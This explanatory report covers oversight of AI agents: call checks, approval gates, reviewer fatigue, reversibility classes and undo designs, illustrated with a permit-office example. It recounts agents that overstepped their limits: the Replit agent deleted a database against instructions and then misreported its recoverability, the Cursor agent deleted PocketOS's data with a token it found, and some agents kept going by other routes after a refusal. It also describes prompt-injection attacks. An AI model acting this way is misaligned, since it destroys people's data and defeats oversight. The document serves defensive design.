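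The published systems handle running totals less well than single calls. Progent's rules refer only to the arguments of one call, so a €500 limit applies to each call regardless of how many came before. Uchibeke acknowledges that OAP judges each call separately and that many small transfers could together exceed a limit. His sample passport lists a daily cap of $25,000, but the sample refund policy checks only the amount of each transaction. The passport also allows $5,000 per transaction and 60 calls a minute, so an agent could move $300,000 in a minute if nothing enforced the daily cap. A draft of the next version adds rules that track totals over a sliding period.

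### Correct in form, wrong on the facts

Suppose an applicant writes, "We won't be building this year." The agent takes this to mean she has withdrawn her project and requests a refund of €80. The claim is open, she paid the fee, the amount is correct for a withdrawn project, and every total is below its cap. But she has only postponed the work, and the fee rule allows no refund for postponement. If no condition in the contract tests whether she withdrew, the office pays a refund she isn't owed.

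The replay of contest messages against 14 models produced many payments of this uncertain kind. In one setting, the agent could pay a single approved recipient if the transfer carried an audit code. Of the 1,293 messages contestants wrote for this setting, 809 got all 14 models to pay that recipient. Uchibeke stresses that the list of recipients shows where the money went, but not whether the person asking was entitled to it or had manipulated the model. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking an agent into preferring one valid product over another.

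The office can turn some facts into records that software can check. For example, it could require a formal entry in the withdrawal record before any refund for a withdrawn project. This helps only if the entry comes from a source other than the agent's reading of the claim, because otherwise the check would compare the agent's interpretation with itself.

Suppose 360 of the year's 600 wrong cases contradict something in the office's records, and the checks stop all 360. The other 240 are well-formed actions based on a misreading. With no other safeguard, the expected loss falls from €12,000 to €4,800, and stricter checks on permissions, formats or amounts won't reduce it further.

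Checks on payments also don't protect an applicant whom the agent wrongly refuses, because a refusal involves no payment. The office could write a contract for refusals too, requiring the agent to open the receipt first and name the rule it relied on. Software could then block a refusal that cites a nonexistent rule, but not one that applies a real rule to the wrong facts.

A check also cannot catch an agent's failure to propose a necessary action. When the customer-service agent failed to put a ticket on hold, it made no faulty request that a program could refuse. A rule about the order of actions helps if a later action depends on the missing one. For example, the office could prevent the agent from closing a claim before sending the decision. But if the agent leaves the claim open, there is no request to check, so the office needs a separate report of claims that have waited too long.

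## Asking a person to approve

An approval gate holds an agent's action until a person accepts or refuses it. This gives a clerk the chance to catch some errors that software misses, such as the agent mistaking a postponed project for a withdrawn one.

### A €450 refund at the gate

A developer has to write such a gate into the program around the agent. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of undated teaching slides, describes the parts. In the permit office, a gate for a €450 refund could work like this:

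1. The agent prepares the refund without paying it. The office's program records the exact action, including the claim, payee, account and amount, and the facts it depends on, such as that nobody has paid this claim before.
2. The program computes a digest of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. The clerk sees the action, its effect and the evidence, and accepts or refuses.
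4. If she accepts, the program stores an approval that contains the digest, her identity, an expiry time 15 minutes away, and a number that works only once.
5. Just before payment, the program computes the digest again and rechecks the facts. If the account has changed, or a colleague has paid the claim in the meantime, the program stops and prepares a new request.
6. The payment system pays, and the program saves a receipt that links the payment to the approval.

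If no clerk answers within 15 minutes, the refund waits. The receipt should come from the payment system, because an agent's own report of what it did can be wrong. UT Austin describes an agent on the coding platform Replit that erased a live database in July 2025, which held records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The user had repeatedly told it to make no changes, but nothing beyond those instructions stopped it from making them, and nobody saw the exact command before it ran. The agent then wrongly claimed that the data could not be recovered.

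A refusal also has to hold if the agent tries another route. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that one interviewee refused several permission requests, but the agent carried on by other means, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it respected the boundary. The permit office's program could attach each refusal to the claim, so the agent can't get the same refund by sending a reworded request to another clerk.

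### Approving a vague plan

Suppose the clerk instead approves a plan to "clear the refund backlog and notify everyone". The agent will choose the claims, amounts and recipients while it works, after her only chance to object. If it then closes 300 claims with missing documents, the program can't check whether she approved that, because there is no exact approved action to compare it with.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives similar examples, adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning lines of work in a code repository. The agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

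Vague consent also causes errors when software stands in for a reviewer. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called a classifier decides whether to block each risky command. In an early test, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a general request, such as "Clean up the PR", as consent to a destructive step the user had never named.

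Plans are still worth showing to people. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans they see, but only 3% of requests to run a single command. Users probably reject some plans because they prefer another approach, but the rejections still suggest that people read plans. A clerk could approve the plan first, to catch a wrong direction early, and then approve each large payment made under it.

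Earlier approvals shouldn't count as approval for a new action. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's estimate of what a user would accept from a ledger of what the user has verifiably permitted. If a clerk has accepted 50 refunds in a row, the agent can more easily predict her decision on the next one, but she hasn't approved it yet.

### What the clerk needs to see

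An approval prompt can state the exact action and still leave out the fact that makes it wrong. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction gets the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, but the prompt doesn't show the earlier step that put raw invoice rows in the file.

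Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each participant judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
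| The same, plus the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the log, with a sentence on the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. It is uncertain whether the sentence, which in the auditor's case would state that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, added any benefit. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the sentence than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each screen.

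The warning that the reviewer reads comes from software that records what the agent did, so the agent can't describe its own action favourably. But the software can only warn about problems it detects. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would have received no warning about the rest.

Many real prompts show less than any of these screens. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 31 of them the user had approved a command without being able to see its effect. For example, a prompt to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. On a refund prompt, the permit office could show the name on the receipt next to the payee's name, and the applicant's own words next to the reason the agent chose.

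### When asking pays

By the earlier loss calculation, an action that nobody reviews costs the office p × L × (1 − r) on average. A reviewer who catches a share d of the errors prevents that share of the loss. If a review costs c, asking pays when

**p × d × L × (1 − r) > c**

or, solved for the size of the loss, when L is greater than c ÷ (p × d × (1 − r)).

Let p be 0.06, d 0.5 and r 0.75, as before, and suppose a review takes four and a half minutes at €40 an hour, which comes to €3. A review then breaks even on a refund of 3 ÷ (0.06 × 0.5 × 0.25) = €400. For the mean refund of €80, a review prevents 60 cents of loss on average and costs five times as much. If the office can recover nothing, the break-even refund falls to €100. The €200 threshold in the refund contract would suit an office that recovers half of its losses.

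The right value for p is the error rate among the actions that reach the gate. Suppose software checks have stopped 360 of the year's 600 wrong cases. Of the remaining 9,640 cases, 240 are wrong, so p falls to about 0.025 and the break-even rises to about €960. That is above the €500 cap on a single refund, so an office that cared only about money would no longer ask. The office may still want a clerk to look at decision letters, because it can't take back a disclosure of someone's address.

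Reviewers also refuse some legitimate actions. With the best of the four screens, participants in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 17 of 120. If each wrong refusal cost the permit office another €3 in staff time, the average review would cost about 40 cents more and the break-even would rise from €400 to about €453. Tang and colleagues also count the cost of interrupting someone separately from the cost of the question, and an office should add the cost of the applicant's wait. Where the law requires a person to oversee a decision, the office has to provide one even if the review costs more than it saves.

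### How many errors reviewers catch

The office can time its reviews and look up how much money it usually recovers. It is much harder to know d, because that depends on how carefully people read.

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's advice when their own information should lead them to reject it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave members of the public and cadets at the US Military Academy an identification task with advice from an AI system. When the task was easy and the advice wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

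Expertise seems to reduce automation bias more generally. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew little about. All four that found no bias used experts doing their own kind of work. The studies that did find bias among experts doing such work found much weaker evidence of it.

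Even experts are open to influence when the right answer is unclear. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with a coding agent that the researchers had randomly assigned to favour one option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. These choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so the study doesn't show that the analysts missed errors. But it suggests that a clerk's agreement with the agent on a borderline refund is weak evidence that the refund is right.

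*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants asked to approve or refuse each action let through about 40% of the excessive ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it.

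If the other values stay the same, these results give the permit office very different thresholds:

| Reviewers | Share of errors caught | Break-even refund |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | 76% | €264 |
| Yan, approval of each action | about 60% | €335 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45% | €444 |
| Anthropic's testers, on average | 13.6% | €1,470 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | €4,000 |

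(A person who clicks without reading costs less than €3, so the last two thresholds are too high for that kind of review. But an office that pays for four and a half minutes of attention needs to know whether it is getting them.)

Differences in test conditions explain part of the spread. In Hossain and colleagues' study, every second action was unsafe, which kept people alert, whereas only about one in 17 refunds a permit clerk sees would be wrong. Anthropic's testers saw a long run of harmless prompts, as users of coding agents do, but they worked in a test environment where they had nothing to lose. Anthropic was also evaluating a product it wanted customers to use instead of those prompts.

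Its classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People caught only six that the classifier had missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Software can therefore be the better reviewer for clearly dangerous commands. The experiment didn't test other kinds of questions, such as whether an applicant has withdrawn or postponed her project.

### Approval by habit

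Users of Claude Code accept 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Anthropic sees the rate as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone doesn't prove this, because most of the commands are probably harmless. In the permit office, a reviewer who caught every error would approve 94% of refunds, and one who missed half the errors would approve 97%.

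The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which repeated requests wear down a reviewer's attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in ordinary work, using 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the early and late reviews of 400 people, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers' comments on specific lines fell by 22% as they gained experience. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same period.

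Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is better. All four of the main agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, so the cause remains uncertain. They suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long unbroken runs of approvals. Both take little enough effort that the permit office could adopt them without knowing the cause.

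Some people stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports about agents and files, users had switched on automatic approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers a field study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

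Approval is less practical for more complex tasks. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* reports human oversight of 87% for simple tasks and 67% for complex ones, and says Anthropic advises against requiring approval for every action. But a programmer can usually run the code to see whether it works, while a permit clerk who approves a refund to the wrong person may not learn of the mistake until the person owed the money complains.

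Rules set in advance could spare people many prompts, but only if the rules determine whether an action is allowed. One group in Yan's experiment could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet about 60% of the excessive actions went through. Participants had personally approved 133 of those 148 actions.

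### Oversight as a formality

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes a broader case against relying on reviewers. Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people can't provide the oversight the policies expect. He argued that requiring it does harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to whoever signed off. Before deploying an algorithm, he wrote, agencies should justify using one at all and show evidence that their form of oversight works.

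The results on approval prompts support his first point, but people don't always defer. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which child protection workers decided which reports to investigate, some with an algorithm's support. The workers didn't follow its predictions mechanically. They shifted investigations toward children at greater risk, and hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%. Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

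Their result counters the claim that human involvement is always an empty formality, but these workers made the decision themselves with advice, while a clerk at an approval gate is only asked to approve a refund the agent has already prepared. If the permit office wants the benefits of the trial, it could have the clerk name the payer from the receipt before she sees whom the agent chose, at least for large refunds.

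It can also produce the evidence Green asks for. Suppose it plants 40 known errors among the requests over a few months and blocks them from paying out. If the clerks catch 20, d is about 0.5, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.65. The break-even refund is then between about €310 and €570, which is a wide range but much narrower than the one from published experiments.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) worry about what happens when no person approves an agent's actions. An agent is useful because people stop watching each step, but someone must still be able to stop a wrong action, judge it independently, repair it and answer the person it affected. All of this now depends on the software and procedures around the agent, a problem Shi and DiFranzo call the reduced-supervision paradox. They warn that a detailed log can pass for accountability even though people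 read it only after the money has gone.

Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Of the 63, 40 clearly described the agent's tools and 37 its records of what it had done. Only six made clear where a check came before a consequential action, while another 40 mentioned checkpoints without enough detail. Four described a checker independent of the agent, two a way to repair the damage, and one a way for people to challenge the result. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, and one person classified them. Most research papers also have no reason to describe a complaints procedure. The audit therefore supports a claim about what developers publish, but provides little evidence of how many working systems lack these controls.

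### Phogat and Rojas

Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection and Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department disagreed in October 2026 about keeping a person in the loop. Phogat wanted one there always, but Rojas doubted that staffing allowed it. Rojas wanted the tools to "do the work, and then report back to us", MeriTalk reported.

They may have had different arrangements in mind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes people as in the loop when they approve each decision, on the loop when they monitor and handle exceptions, and over the loop when they set objectives and review overall results. If Phogat meant approval of each decision, the permit office would need 750 hours a year to review its 10,000 cases, nearly half of one clerk's working time. An office without those hours would probably keep the rule but shorten the reviews, making oversight the formality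 Green describes.

Rojas's approach has its own weakness, because a report after the event comes too late if the action is irreversible. His view is more convincing for €80 refunds, and Phogat's is more convincing for decisions that could do someone lasting harm.

### Every case, a batch, the exceptions or a sample

An office can spread a clerk's attention in several ways. The table uses invented figures to compare them for the permit office, before any other checks. It assumes that a clerk who scans lists of 40 refunds spends 50 cents' worth of time on each and catches 20% of the errors, and that software picks out 500 unusual cases, half of them wrong.

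| What the clerk reviews | Cost of review | Errors stopped | Remaining loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €0 | 0 | €12,000 | €12,000 |
| Every refund before payment | €30,000 | 300 | €6,000 | €36,000 |
| Lists of 40 refunds before payment | €5,000 | 120 | €9,600 | €14,600 |
| 500 unusual cases before payment | €1,500 | 125 | €9,500 | €11,000 |
| A random 200 cases after payment | €600 | 0 | €12,000 | €12,600 |

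Batch review is quick because the clerk can compare similar refunds side by side, and a duplicate stands out on a list. But one wrong account number among 40 is easy to miss. The office also has to decide what her approval covers if an entry changes afterwards. With a single digest for the whole list, one corrected amount would stop all 40 payments, whereas the other 39 could go ahead if each refund had its own digest.

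Exception review is the only option in the table that costs less than doing nothing, but it depends entirely on which cases the software selects. At the mean refund of €80, a review breaks even when 30% of the selected cases are wrong. A refund based on a confident misreading may look ordinary, and in this example the clerk never sees 350 of the 600 errors.

Checking a random sample stops no payments, but it can reveal an error that the agent repeats in every case. Suppose the clerk checks four of each week's 200 refunds and the agent has misread a new fee rule. If she has an even chance of spotting the mistake in each case, independent of the others, she has a one in 16 chance of missing it in all four. An office that finds the mistake after a week loses about €4,000, compared with €200,000 if nobody notices for a year. But if she misreads the new rule in the same way as the agent, she will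 approve all four, so the office should give the sample to someone who had no part in writing the agent's instructions.

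## Undoing an action, or making up for it

Suppose a clerk checking a sample of finished cases on Thursday finds one that the agent got wrong on Monday. The agent mistook the architect for the payer, entered the refund under her name, sent her €80, and wrote her a letter containing her client's home address. The clerk can fix the permit record by restoration, which returns the affected state to exactly what it was before the action. She can't take the money back herself, so she asks the architect to return it. This is compensation, a second action that offsets the first without erasing it. The bank statement will always show two transfers, and the client will have waited longer for her refund. The clerk can't undo the disclosure of the client's address to the architect.

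In the loss calculation, restoration and compensation both raise r, the share of a loss that the office recovers. Restoration is usually cheaper and more certain, so the office needs to know beforehand which of its agent's actions can be undone.

### Three conditions for restoring a record

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, name three conditions for exact restoration:

1. A version history, or a copy made before the action, holds the earlier state in full.
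2. The principal can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The permit record meets all three conditions if the system keeps old versions, the clerk's account can restore them, and only staff can read the record. If only the IT department can restore old versions, the record fails the second condition for the clerk. The payment also fails the second condition, because the office cannot access the architect's bank account. The letter fails the third as soon as the architect opens it. An audit log that lists every old value meets the first condition but may not help with the others.

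### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. The last column applies the classes to the permit agent's six steps.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Permit agent's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone | Read the application, identify the payer, apply the fee rule |
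| R1, restorable | The three conditions hold | Act, then notify someone | Amend the permit record |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | None |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Pay |
| R4, irreversible | A disclosure, or damage that nobody can recall or make up for | Never act alone | Send the decision |

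The payment belongs in R3 because the office can recover the money only if the architect or her bank cooperates. If the office instead credited refunds to an applicant's account with the city, to use toward later fees, it could cancel a wrong credit itself. The step would then belong in R2 until the applicant spent the credit.

An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and any action the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. A saved copy can lower an action's class only if the software confirms the copy before the action runs, and it can never lower the class of a disclosure.

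Waghmare and Sufi apply a more lenient rule when a change to a record automatically sends someone a notification. They classify the action by whether the record itself is recoverable, but acknowledge that a reviewer who counted every notification might choose a higher class. A permit office whose system emails applicants about each amendment has reason to count those emails, because an applicant may act on an incorrect one within minutes.

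Under the suggested policy, the permit agent could never finish a case alone, since every case ends with a letter. The office would again need a clerk to review 10,000 cases a year. But the classes measure whether someone can undo an action, not how much harm it does. A correct decision sent to the right person can't be undone but does no harm, and a wrong permit record could mislead an inspector before someone restores it. Waghmare and Sufi don't intend the classes to replace judgments of severity, and they allow an institution to authorise an R4 action explicitly. The office could authorise standard letters to the payer named in its receipts ledger and require approval for all others.

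### 536 tools and one reviewer

Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels, with AI assistance, for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Most of the tools only read data. They labeled 115 tools R4, which is 21.5% of the total but 57% of the 203 that do more than read.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. For most, an AI system proposed the ratings and he approved them in batches.

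| Draft label | Tools with this label | Tools that Sufi rated | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 34 | 30 |
| Total | 536 | 148 | 75 |

Of the 73 ratings that didn't match, 67 were higher than the draft label. The disagreement over R1 matters most for an institution, because R1 is the only class in which the agent changes things without asking first. Sufi kept only one of the 31 tools with a draft label of R1 and moved five to R4. If his ratings held for the whole collection, about 31% of the tools would be irreversible. However, he was reviewing his own project's labels and could see AI suggestions, so neither set of ratings is a reliable standard. Still, their disagreement shows that a permit office should test the undo itself before letting its agent act on someone else's R1 label.

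MCP lets toolmakers add their own hints, such as whether a tool only reads or might destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from their draft label for 118. These included all 13 tools labeled R2, because the hints can't express compensation. An office relying on the hints would have allowed an action without approval in 20 cases where the draft labels required it, and asked for approval in 41 cases where they didn't.

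Waghmare and Sufi tested the classes as an approval rule by replaying 2,158 recorded agent runs from AgentDojo and a customer-service benchmark. An injection had succeeded in 47 of the runs, and in 29 of these they could identify the action that carried it out. Their rule would have held all 29 actions for approval, while a simpler rule that requires approval only for writes would have held 18. On 1,209 harmless runs, their rule would have made 1,904 approval requests and the simpler one 1,895.

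All 11 additional actions came from tasks in a workplace chat. The rule stops them only because it treats a web visit as a possible leak once an agent has read data, since the agent could send that data out in its request. If web visits count as ordinary reading, the rule stops only 18 actions, the same number as the simpler rule. The result is therefore better evidence for watching web requests than for sorting actions by how easily someone can undo them.

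The classes also did little to reduce interruptions. Of 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, 119 would have finished without an approval request, compared with 118 under the simpler rule. All the recordings came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and newer models may act differently. A replay can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions.

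### A colleague's later work

Undoing an action can erase information added after it. Suppose the agent enters a wrong refund in a permit record at nine, and at ten a clerk adds a note that the site has a gas leak. If the office then restores the copy it saved before nine, it removes both the refund entry and the note. The restored record matches the saved copy, so a check that only compares the two would pass.

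Waghmare and Sufi tested ways for software to undo an agent's change to a text file after a colleague had edited the same file. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's change erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. A second method, which restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent did, kept the colleague's work in all eight but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current one. It removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line.

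In a database, the office can reverse a single field and make the reversal conditional:

```
set     refund entry of permit 2291 to "none"
only if it still reads "€80 to the architect"
```

The clerk's note is in another field, so the reversal doesn't change it. If someone has already corrected the refund entry, the condition fails and the correction stays. In Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, these reversals restored the right value when a colleague had changed another row, and did nothing when a colleague had changed the same one. They didn't test reversals during which someone else writes to the record.

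For larger mistakes, cloud provider Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* explains how to create a copy of the database as it stood at a chosen moment, alongside the live one. Staff can then compare the two and copy back only the rows they need. If the permit agent had misread a fee rule for a week, the office could recover that week's refund entries without losing any of the inspectors' notes.

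Tests like these can also show that an undo command doesn't fully work. In Git, a system that tracks versions of code, Waghmare and Sufi had labelled saving a change as restorable. The documented undo command restored everything they measured in an ordinary case, but when the agent had been in the middle of merging two versions, the same command lost the information that a merge was under way.

### Sagas

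The idea of compensation is much older than AI agents. An ordinary database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. While it runs, other users may have to wait for the records it is using. A wait of a few milliseconds hardly matters, but a two-day wait while a refund case stays open would be impractical.

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Other users can work with the database between the steps. If the sequence can't finish, the database runs compensating transactions to make up for the steps already completed.

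In the permit office, the agent might enter the refund in the permit record, reserve €80 in the refund account, and then find that the bank rejects the payee's account. The office's program would release the €80 and mark the refund entry as cancelled rather than delete it, because an accountant might already have included the entry in a report, and the cancelled entry would show why the figures changed.

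A database can give this guarantee because each compensation is just another change to its own records. Once the office has paid the architect, compensation means getting the money back from her, and she may refuse or have spent it. The office could also reclaim the money twice if the reply to its first request got lost.

### Changing the tools instead of the model

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to users who change their minds while an agent is working. It sorts actions into four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. It uses "idempotent" for actions that only read, although programmers usually use the word for any action that has the same effect whether it runs once or twice. The other three classes roughly match R1, R2 and R4, and the paper has no separate class for actions that are merely hard to recover from.

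The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class a message to an outsider as irreversible because the recipient can't unlearn what it says. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a client's address to an architect. An office should therefore classify a message by its content as well as by the tool that sends it.

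A clerk might tell the permit agent halfway through a case that the refund should be €40 rather than €80. If the agent has only read files, it can carry on with the new amount without extra work. If it has already paid €80, somebody must recover €40, however capable the model is. Zhai and colleagues conclude that only changes to the tools or the order of steps can reduce this extra work, such as adding a way to cancel an action or leaving irreversible steps until last. Their proof follows directly from how they define the classes. A better model could still make such conflicts rarer by asking about the amount before paying.

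They also built a program that finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request, undoes or compensates for the work from that point on, and replans the rest. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the results were about as good as those from starting over, which threw away 14.6 times as many steps. The tools were simulated and came with correct labels, but a real office would have to work out the labels itself.

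### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane's company PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026 it hosted its database on Railway. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes what happened on Friday 24 April.

Cursor, a programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage area that holds a database. It found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single deletion command. Railway's API, which programs use to send it commands, didn't require confirmation. Within nine seconds, the command had deleted the database that PocketOS's customers relied on.

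The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The model produced this explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he said he didn't know it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab gave Railway's side four days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had account-wide access, the broadest kind. Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, but Abdelwahab conceded that its website didn't make the choice obvious. Those tokens mainly limit where a program can act rather than what it can do there, so one that covered the live project might still have allowed the deletion. When critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied that the agent had found the access itself, according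 to Information Age.

The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Techzine reported that months of data could not be fully recovered.

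That turned out to be wrong, and on Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the company keeps disaster backups in addition to users' own backups. His team restored the data within 30 minutes of reaching Crane. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion command had made the backups look unavailable on the website, and that Railway stores its disaster backups offsite.

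Railway already kept volumes recoverable for 48 hours if someone deleted them through its dashboard, the website where people manage their projects. This safeguard could have prevented most of the trouble, but it didn't cover volumes deleted through the API.

A person had recently run into the same gap. On 13 April, a customer who had deleted the wrong one of two volumes through the API asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. The employee didn't mention disaster backups.

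On 1 May, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through the API would now also take effect only after 48 hours. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway had delayed the deletion of backups as well, and that the problem "can't happen moving forward". However, the change didn't cover every way to lose a database. About a week later, another customer asked on the help forum about a volume replaced by accident, in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026). The answer was that a deleted volume stays recoverable for 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" for a wiped one.

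Under the three conditions, the deletion was R3 because a copy of PocketOS's data existed but Crane couldn't restore it without Railway. For two days, though, everyone outside Railway had reason to think it was R4. Recovering the data couldn't undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms. And because PocketOS had restarted from the three-month-old copy, the recovery had to preserve any bookings made after the restart, just as the clerk's note about the gas leak had to be preserved.

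### Drafts, holding periods and delayed deletion

An institution can make many actions easier to undo by putting time between the agent's request and its final effect.

| Action | How to delay the effect | Undo during the delay | Remedy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend a permit record | Save a draft for a clerk to release | Discard the draft | Restore the earlier version |
| Delete a document | Move it to a bin for 30 days | Take it out of the bin | Use a backup, if there is one |
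| Pay a refund | Hold it for two days | Cancel it | Ask for the money back |
| Send a decision | Keep it in the outbox until the evening | Remove it | Send a correction |

A draft gives the strongest protection, because nothing happens until someone releases it. In May 2026, a Railway customer believed that Railway's own agent had erased a live database (danniel-porto, 2026, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). An automated reply pointed out that the customer's screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded". The agent had only prepared the deletion, which never took effect.

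Drafts still need a person to release them, whereas a holding period ends by itself. For a refund, it could work like this:

1. The agent requests the payment, and the payment system reserves the €80.
2. The office's program emails the payer named in the receipts ledger, giving the amount, the payment date and the last digits of the account number.
3. If nobody objects or cancels within two days, the payment system pays.
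4. The decision letter goes out only after the payment.

The email address has to come from the ledger, because an agent that has mistaken the architect for the payer would otherwise write to the architect. The email should also contain as little as possible, because the office can't recall it.

For large refunds to new accounts, the office could split the payment, sending €1 first and the rest after the payee confirms receipt. This would catch a mistyped account number, but not a payment to the architect, who could truthfully confirm that the euro had arrived.

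*Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*, from the image-recognition software company Roboflow, describes a bin that keeps deleted items for 30 days. The same rule applies to the website and the API, which closes the gap that harmed PocketOS. But a user can also empty the bin immediately. An agent that may delete documents should therefore not have permission to empty the bin, or it could permanently delete a document in two calls.

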